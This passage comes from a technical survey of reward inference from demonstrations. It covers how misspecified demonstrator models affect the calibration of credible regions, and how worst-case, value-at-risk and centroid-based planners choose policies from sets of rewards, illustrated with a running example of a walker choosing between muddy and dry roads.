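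Lin and colleagues simulated 1,000 decision-makers who perceived the true parameters multiplied by random factors between 0.5 and 2, plus noise. With 50 validation decisions, the set explained new decisions more often than the target rate, and with 100 or 200 the rate was closer to the target. Compared with planning from a single estimate, recommendations from the set reduced the true excess cost by 20–30% in a shortest-path problem and by 40–57% in a knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack within a weight limit). With only 160 decisions in total, the set brought no benefit. These are good results for recommendations, but Lin and colleagues measured coverage only of decisions.

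### Correcting the width of the posterior

A Bayesian can keep the standard demonstrator model and change how strongly the posterior responds to the data. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\tau(R|D) \propto P(D|R)^\tau\,P(R).$$

In large samples, raising the likelihood to the power $\tau$ multiplies the posterior variance by $1/\tau$. For the habitual walker, whose observer counts each weekly choice five times, $\tau = 1/5$ removes the excess confidence. In general the analyst doesn't know the right power. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, warn that such a constant is hard to choose and can greatly affect the stated uncertainty.

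Their alternative estimates the correction from the data. Let $m(\theta)$ be the slope of the total log-likelihood at parameter $\theta$, and let $W(\theta)$ estimate the variance of $m(\theta)/\sqrt n$. For one parameter, their posterior is

$$\pi_Q(\theta) \propto P(\theta)\,W(\theta)^{-1/2}\exp\Big(-\frac{m(\theta)^2}{2nW(\theta)}\Big).$$

Near the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$, the slope is about $-nV(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $V$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood. If $J$ is the limit of $W$, the exponent becomes $-nV^2(\theta-\hat\theta)^2/(2J)$. The posterior variance is therefore $J/(nV^2)$, which matches the sampling variance of the estimate. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because in several dimensions $J$ sits between two inverses of $V$.

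The repair works only if $W$ accounts for the error. For the habitual walker, the observer has to estimate $W$ from weekly totals, because a variance based on single mornings would not reflect the habit and would leave the region too narrow.

Bagging reaches a similar width by resampling. The analyst draws many new datasets of size $M$ from the recorded choices, with replacement, computes a posterior from each and averages them. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, cite a result by Huggins and Miller that the averaged posterior has a variance of about

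$$\frac{1}{c}\Big(\frac{1}{nV}+\frac{J}{nV^2}\Big), \qquad c = M/n.$$

With $c = 1$ this always exceeds the sandwich variance, so the region is somewhat too wide. If the model is correct, a nominal 95% region contains the true value about 99.4% of the time.

Averaging full posteriors is slow, so Fan and colleagues average fast variational approximations that treat the parameters as independent. These approximations usually understate the uncertainty. The researchers prove that bagging recovers the missing correlations in large samples, and that adjusting the individual variances then gives the right width.

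None of these methods moves the centre of the posterior away from the pseudo-true reward. Frazier and colleagues define a well-calibrated region as one that contains the pseudo-true value with the stated probability. The pseudo-true value can also be the true value. In one of their examples, a linear regression models the average outcome correctly but the noise incorrectly, and its coefficients still converge to the true values.

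The table compares the habitual walker with the Boltzmann-rational walker, whose observer assumes $\beta = 2$ instead of 1. Both walkers have $w = 2$. The figures are the coverage of nominal 95% regions under the usual normal approximation. The habitual walker's corrections are based on whole weeks.

| Posterior | Habitual walker, large samples | Wrong $\beta$, 100 mornings | Wrong $\beta$, 1,000 mornings |
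|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Tempered, $\tau = 1/5$ | 95% | 48% | 0% |
| Sandwich | 95% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Bagged, $c = 1$ | 97% | 5% | 0% |

With the wrong $\beta$, the sandwich correction changes nothing. The pseudo-true penalty of 1.75 reproduces the walker's 73% exactly, so $J = V$ and the observer cannot tell from the data that the model is wrong. Tempering helps with a small sample only because it widens the region enough to include the true penalty of 2. With $\tau = 0.1$, coverage is about 96% after 100 mornings but practically zero again after 1,000. To keep the true penalty in the region, the observer would have to lower $\tau$ in inverse proportion to the number of mornings, and would then learn almost nothing from the extra ones.

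### Adding unknowns to the demonstrator model

The observer can move the centre only by changing the demonstrator model, for example by treating $\beta$ as unknown. The walker's choices at one fork determine only the product $\beta(2w-3)$, which is 1 when she takes the dry road on 73% of mornings. So $w = 1.5 + 1/(2\beta)$, and each plausible $\beta$ gives a different penalty $w$. The table shows the resulting sets with unlimited data.

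| Assumption about the walker | Set for $w$ |
|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 2 |
| $\beta$ between 0.5 and 2 | 1.75 to 2.5 |
| $\beta$ between 0.1 and 10 | 1.55 to 6.5 |
| She takes the better road more often than the worse one | 1.5 to 10 |

Every set in the table contains the true value. The widest one no longer depends on the size or form of her errors, and it is as wide as the set for an optimal walker who always takes the dry road.

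More varied data can make up for the missing assumption. At the new fork, where the muddy road is better for penalties below 5, her log-odds of taking it are $\beta(5-w)$. With $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the log-odds are 1 for the dry road at the old fork and 3 for the muddy road at the new one. Dividing the second by the first gives $5-w = 3(2w-3)$, so $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. But this assumes that she is equally reliable at both forks. If her $\beta$ were 2 at the new fork, the same calculation would give a penalty of 1.77 instead of 2.

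Norets and Shimizu treat both the shape and the scale of the noise as unknown. They instead fix the value of one coefficient in the reward, as the walker's observer fixes the step cost. This loses no generality as long as the analyst has the sign of that coefficient right. They also prove that, for any distribution of the noise, some finite mixture of extreme value distributions gives exactly the same choice probabilities, so their model can reproduce the behaviour of someone whose noise has a different form.

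In their simulations, the standard model gave misleading results when the real noise did not follow an extreme value distribution, especially in predictions for a changed environment, while their flexible model remained reliable. The fork shows how this can happen. Suppose a walker has $w = 4.5$ and her noise is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation that the Boltzmann model assumes for $\beta = 1$. She takes the muddy road about once in 2,100 mornings. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer a penalty of 5.3 from so few slips, because that model gives large errors a higher probability than normal noise does. The observer would then predict that she usually takes the dry road at the new fork, when she actually prefers the muddy one.

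### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because she is still learning what she likes or how the environment works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards she receives. Their weakest assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning her average loss per step goes to zero over time.

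The observer can then learn what is best for her. With a single repeated choice, an observer who predicts that her latest action is the best one has a total loss at most 1 greater than hers. With several states, the observer uses her latest action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the full reward. For any algorithm, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to time, so the average error does not go to zero.

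Suppose a new walker takes the muddy road on her first ten mornings and the dry road after that. An observer who models her as optimal from the start concludes that $w = 1.5$. Under the no-regret assumption, the set is 1.5 to 10, because ten early mistakes are compatible with any penalty in that range. If the observer instead assumes that she lost at most 20 in total over the first 100 mornings, the set narrows to between 1.39 and 2.5. This limit, an average of 0.2 per morning, is again a declared one, and coverage again depends on whether it is true.

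Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known $\beta$ and whose estimates of her own rewards converge to the truth. The observer chooses the rewards whose Boltzmann probabilities match the frequencies of her actions so far, with the sum of the rewards fixed in advance. Under this assumption, they can bound the error in every reward. A similar guarantee for the predicted choice probabilities is still a conjecture.

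Even if the estimate converges to the true penalty, credible intervals may miss that penalty at first. Suppose that for the first 20 mornings the Boltzmann-rational walker thinks the mud penalty $w$ is 0, then realises that it is 2. After 100 mornings, the estimate is 1.69 on average, and a typical 95% interval is 1.49 to 1.89, which excludes 2. After 1,000 mornings, the estimate is 1.97 and the interval is 1.90 to 2.03. After $n$ mornings, the bias from her early mistakes shrinks like $1/n$, while the interval's width shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the interval eventually covers the true penalty at close to the nominal rate. If she learned so slowly that her total error grew faster than $\sqrt n$, the bias could shrink more slowly than the interval's width, and coverage might never recover.

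## How the size of the set changes a worst-case planner's choices

A planner that receives a set of rewards has to pick one policy, even when the rewards disagree about which policy is best. A worst-case planner finds the lowest return that each policy could earn under any reward in the set, then picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. For a set $C$, this gives the guaranteed value

$$G(C) = \max_\pi \min_{R\in C} V^\pi_R,$$

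where $V^\pi_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. If the true reward is in $C$, the planner will earn at least this much on average.

Enlarging the set can only lower the guaranteed value or leave it unchanged. Suppose $C'$ contains all of $C$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that the planner picks for $C'$. Every reward in $C$ is also in $C'$, so

$$G(C') = \min_{R\in C'} V^{\pi'}_R \;\le\; \min_{R\in C} V^{\pi'}_R \;\le\; G(C).$$

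### A new route for the walker

Suppose a planner has to choose a route for the walker in a new place. The muddy route has return $-(5+w)$, where $w$ is her mud penalty, and the dry route has return $-9$, so the muddy route is better if $w$ is below 4. If the set for $w$ has upper end $u$, the muddy route's worst return is $-(5+u)$, and the guaranteed value is the larger of $-(5+u)$ and $-9$. This value falls from $-7$ to $-9$ as $u$ rises from 2 to 4. When $u$ is above 4, the planner takes the dry route and the guaranteed value stays at $-9$.

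If the true $w$ is 2, the muddy route costs 7, and a planner that goes dry loses 2. Observing an optimal walker who always took the dry road at her usual fork gives a feasible set of 1.5 to 10, which makes the planner go dry and incur this loss. More demonstrations might raise the lower end from 1.5 to 3.9, but the planner would still go dry. Lowering the upper end to 3.9 would change its choice. The width of the interval is a poor guide to the planner's choice, since an interval from 3.9 to 4.1 leads to the dry route, while one from 0 to 3.9 leads to the muddy route despite being almost 20 times as wide.

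The upper end of 10 is the observer's cap, so here the cap determines the planner's route. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that with unbounded rewards the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, and notes that nobody knows what bias a particular bound introduces.

The actual return can rise even when the guarantee falls. Suppose the dry route might also have a toll of up to 7, although it actually has none. With $w$ between 1.5 and 10, the dry route's worst return is now $-16$ and the muddy route's is $-15$, so the planner takes the muddy one. The guarantee drops from $-9$ to $-15$, but the walker's actual return rises from $-9$ to $-7$.

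If the observer's model of the demonstrator is wrong, every reward in the resulting set can favour the wrong route. The observer who treated an optimal walker as Boltzmann-rational reported a region of 4.2 to 10, although $w$ was 2. Every penalty in that region favours the dry route, so the planner calculates that going dry can't lose anything. With the feasible set of 1.5 to 10, it would still go dry, but it would calculate a worst-case loss of 2.5, so another demonstration could be worth having.

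The opposite mistake is also possible. The observer who treated a Boltzmann-rational walker as optimal reported the single value 1.5. Given that value, the planner correctly takes the muddy route, but it computes a worst-case return of $-6.5$ and the walker gets $-7$.

### Choosing a level means choosing a risk

A planner with a posterior can leave improbable rewards out of its set. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows how the credible level then determines the risk. For an action $a$ and a tolerated risk $\alpha$, the value at risk $V_\alpha(a)$ is the largest utility that $a$ attains with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Simeone proves that it equals the best worst-case utility over all sets that hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the probability:

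$$V_\alpha(a) = \max_{C:\,\Pr(C)\ge 1-\alpha}\ \min_{w\in C} u(w,a),$$

where $u(w,a)$ is the utility of $a$ if the unknown is $w$.

To prove this, let $m$ be the action's worst utility on a given set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The action's utility is then at least $m$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so its value at risk is at least $m$. Conversely, the set of all $w$ for which the utility is at least $V_\alpha(a)$ has probability at least $1-\alpha$ by definition of $V_\alpha(a)$, and the worst utility on that set is at least $V_\alpha(a)$.

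Someone who plans for the worst case in a 95% set therefore accepts a 5% risk of doing worse than that case. Any 95% credible region gives a valid lower bound on the plan's value at that level of confidence, but a region chosen for the decision gives the highest bound. On the muddy route, only high penalties do harm, so the best set leaves out the highest values of $w$.

The table applies this to an observer who saw nine dry choices and one muddy one at the old fork, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior on $w$ from 0 to 10.

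| Tolerated risk | Best set for judging the muddy route | Muddy route's value at risk | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 3.7 | −8.7 | Muddy |
| 5% | 0 to 4.1 | −9.1 | Dry |
| 1% | 0 to 4.9 | −9.9 | Dry |
| 0% | 0 to 10 | −15 | Dry |

The planner changes its route when the tolerated risk reaches 5.9%, the posterior probability that $w$ is above 4. A planner that uses the highest-density region takes the dry route until the tolerated risk reaches 7.6%, because this region also leaves out some low penalties and so has to include higher ones to contain the same probability. At a credible level of 93%, which corresponds to a tolerated risk of 7%, the two planners take different routes with the same posterior.

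The risk is a posterior probability, so the promise is only as good as the prior and the demonstrator model.

### Planning for every reward that fits an expert

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, built a worst-case planner for sets of this kind. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, with every weight between −1 and 1. As in Kim and colleagues' later method, each expert has a declared limit $\epsilon$ on her loss, and the planner keeps only the weights under which every expert stays within her limit. The experts may work in different environments.

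They explain the idea with two routes. An expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With $\epsilon = 25$, both rewards fit, because the top route earns at most 20 less than the best route under either one. The planner therefore takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. If these were the only two candidate rewards and $\epsilon$ were below 20, only the first would fit, and the planner would take the top route, which would guarantee 100.

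The planner's choice also depends on each reward's zero point. If we add 30 to both returns under the reward that favours the bottom route, that reward still favours the bottom route by 20. But the top route's worst return is now 100 and the bottom route's is 90, so the planner switches to the top. An observer often can't infer such constants from behaviour in one environment, so a worst-case planner's choice can depend on how the observer normalises the rewards. In the walker's example, the fixed step cost determines the constants.

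Huang and colleagues treat planning as a game between a planner that picks a policy and an adversary that picks a reward from the set. In each round of their practical algorithm, the planner computes the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past rewards plus some random noise. The adversary then picks the reward in the set that is worst for the planner's past policies, again with noise. The final policy mixes the policies from all rounds equally. After $T$ rounds, its guarantee falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Minimising the worst-case loss relative to the best policy for each reward is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli note that this is computationally intractable in general.

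In the main experiment, the expert's policy came from a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, whose rewards ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. The worst-case planner then had to reach a goal worth 10 in a 50-by-50 grid in which a fifth of the cells were a new type of terrain. In 100 runs with $\epsilon = 0.5$, it avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. A baseline planner, given the true rewards of the four familiar types and a random reward between −1 and 0 for the new one, often crossed the new terrain. When moves went in a random direction 10% of the time, the worst-case planner stayed further away from the new terrain but couldn't avoid it entirely.

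This caution comes from the bounds on the weights. The expert never met the new terrain, so the set includes the worst value the bounds allow, and the planner would have avoided that terrain even if it had been the best in the grid. Huang and colleagues measured how much of each path crossed each type of terrain, not the return under a true reward, so the experiment shows that the planner avoids unfamiliar terrain but not how much return it loses by taking detours.

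Their other experiment changed the set. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right. One expert had learned in an environment with only the blue block, where each step at the block gave a reward of −2. Given this expert's policy alone, the planner stayed in a narrow range slightly right of the centre and avoided both blocks. The researchers then added an expert from an environment with only the yellow block, where each step at the block gave a reward of 2. With both experts, the planner moved over a wider range that extended further to the right. The second expert shrank the set by ruling out rewards that made the yellow block harmful, and this changed the planner's choice.

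### Adjusting the planner's caution

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user set how cautious the planner should be. Brown and Niekum had bounded the value at risk of a policy that the robot already had, but finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems. The 2020 method, BROIL, uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst share of cases. BROIL maximises

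$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi_R] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[V^\pi_R],$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 for the most cautious planner to 1 for one that considers only the posterior average. Here $\alpha$ is the level and not the tolerated risk, so $\alpha = 0.99$ means averaging over the worst 1%.

CVaR also accounts for how bad the bad cases are. For the walker's new route and the posterior in the table, the average $w$ over the worst tenth is 4.2. The muddy route's CVaR at the 90% level is therefore $-9.2$, so the planner takes the dry route, whereas it would choose the muddy route based on that route's value at risk of $-8.7$.

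BROIL is also a worst-case planner over a set of rewards. With $N$ sampled rewards $R_i$, CVaR is the lowest weighted average of their returns when no weight $q_i$ can exceed $1/(N(1-\alpha))$. Return is linear in the reward, so each weighted average of returns is the return under the averaged reward $\sum_i q_i R_i$. Maximising CVaR therefore means maximising the worst-case return over the set of these averaged rewards. Raising $\alpha$ enlarges the set, and raising $\lambda$ pulls all its members towards the posterior mean, until only the mean is left at $\lambda = 1$.

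Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory that must decide, at each of four stages of a machine's ageing, whether to replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but it has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. There were no demonstrations, so the planner used 2,000 reward functions drawn from a prior, with $\alpha = 0.99$. At $\lambda = 1$ it never replaced parts. As $\lambda$ fell, it became more likely to replace them, and at $\lambda = 0$ it sometimes did so in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. The cautious policies had slightly lower expected returns but did much better in the worst 1% of cases.

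The other test used a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost and an exit in one corner. The planner had one demonstration, which stayed on white cells all the way to the exit. The demonstration did not cover the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior with $\beta = 10$ and set $\alpha$ to 0.95. They ran BROIL once on the policy's return and once on the policy's return minus the demonstrator's.

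At $\lambda = 1$, the planner took the shortcut through red. At $\lambda = 0$, the version that subtracted the demonstrator's return avoided red entirely, and it increasingly favored the shortcut as $\lambda$ rose. The version that used the plain return cut through a red cell even at $\lambda = 0$. In its worst cases, white cells also carried large penalties and red cells only slightly larger ones, so a short path was the safest. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels much of the penalty for white cells, because she also walked on them. As with the 30 points in the two-route example, changing the zero of each reward changed which path was the cautious choice.

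BROIL did better than LPAL, an older worst-case method that uses a larger set of rewards. LPAL plans for every reward within the bounds, however unlikely the demonstration makes it, and so discards useful information from the demonstration. It compares the policy's return with the demonstrator's, and since its set contains the opposite of every reward, it can never guarantee an improvement and can at best collect the same features as the demonstrator. In the grid, its policy therefore avoided red but wandered at random and often took a long time to leave.

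The comparison favours BROIL, though, because Brown and colleagues scored the methods on the same posterior that BROIL optimises and had no true reward to check against. The posterior also depended on the assumed $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the return version chose a different action from the demonstrator in one state, because the model allows for occasional mistakes in the demonstration. With a much larger $\beta$, it copied every action.

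### Planning with one representative reward

A planner can instead pick one reward from the middle of the set and plan for that. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the Chebyshev centre, the point that minimises the largest distance to any member of the set. For the interval from 1.5 to 10, this is 5.75, which can be wrong by at most 4.25, whereas an arbitrary member could be wrong by up to 8.5.

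The centre of the set may lie outside it. If a credible region for $w$ consisted of two intervals, 0 to 1 and 9 to 10, its centre would be 5, which the observer has excluded as improbable.

Their experiment estimates how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one driving policy to another. Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, so her true preference is 0.39. The algorithm received a total of six demonstrations and comparisons. The preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards that fitted this feedback. The algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.20, with a largest possible error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive values, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice prefers, and a user who saw only the 0.20 would not know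 this.

A planner that uses a representative reward can also choose differently from the worst-case planner. Suppose the walker's set is 1.5 to 6. The centre is 3.75, so a planner that uses it takes the muddy route and expects a return of $-8.75$. If $w$ is 2, it gets $-7$, which is better than the worst-case planner's $-9$, but if $w$ is 6, it gets $-11$. The lower end of the set also matters to this planner, because raising it from 1.5 to 3 moves the centre to 4.5, and the planner then takes the dry route.

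In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue that worst-case planning can be too conservative and that picking an arbitrary reward is too optimistic. They use the average reward over the set instead. An ordinary planner can then find the policy with the smallest average loss, as it can with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean.

The average depends on how the analyst weights the rewards, and equal weights favor some policies over others. With a uniform prior on $w$ from 0 to 10, the dry road at the old fork has an 85% probability of being optimal before anyone has watched the walker. Lazzati and Metelli therefore bound the values and advantages instead of the rewards, which gives every deterministic policy the same prior weight when the demonstrator is optimal. The policies may not have equal weight in a new environment.

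With these bounds, if the demonstrator is optimal and takes one action in each state, the average reward is 1 for the action she takes in a state she visits and 0 for the other actions there. In states she never visits, every action gets the same reward. The analyst can compute this average reward from the demonstrations alone. If the demonstrator can reach 100 states and each demonstration has at least a 10% chance of visiting any given one, 77 demonstrations are enough to compute it exactly with 95% probability. If the demonstrator model is correct, the best policy for this reward in the original environment is also optimal under her true reward.

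The formula can fail in new environments because it rewards the demonstrator's actions rather than their results. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, it gives the logarithm of each action's probability, a reward that Rawat and Rust call trivial because it only describes habits. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that the formula could cause errors in new environments, but defend it as the best choice on average when the analyst has no other information.

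Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations in 10-by-10 grids where each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new environment. The resulting policies mostly directed the agent to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the states where she had taken them. If she had pressed the right arrow to reach something on the right, she would now need to press the left one. The simulations had no true reward, so they can't show how much reward she would lose through this repetition. The method also treats each state separately, so what it infers about one muddy cell doesn't carry over to others. Every cell on the walker's new route is new to her, so the method gives the planner no reason to prefer either road.
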